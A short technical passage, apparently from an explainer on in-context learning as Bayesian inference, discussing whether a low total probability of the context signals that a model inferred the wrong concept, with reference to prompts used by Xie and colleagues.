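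A developer could watch for such failures by checking the total probability of the context, which the posterior weights don't show. In the example with two kinds of player, both gave the context a tiny probability, and an ordinary game of the same length might have had a far higher one. But a low total doesn't always mean failure. The joined examples in Xie and colleagues' prompts were also very improbable as ordinary text, yet the models often inferred the right concept from them.
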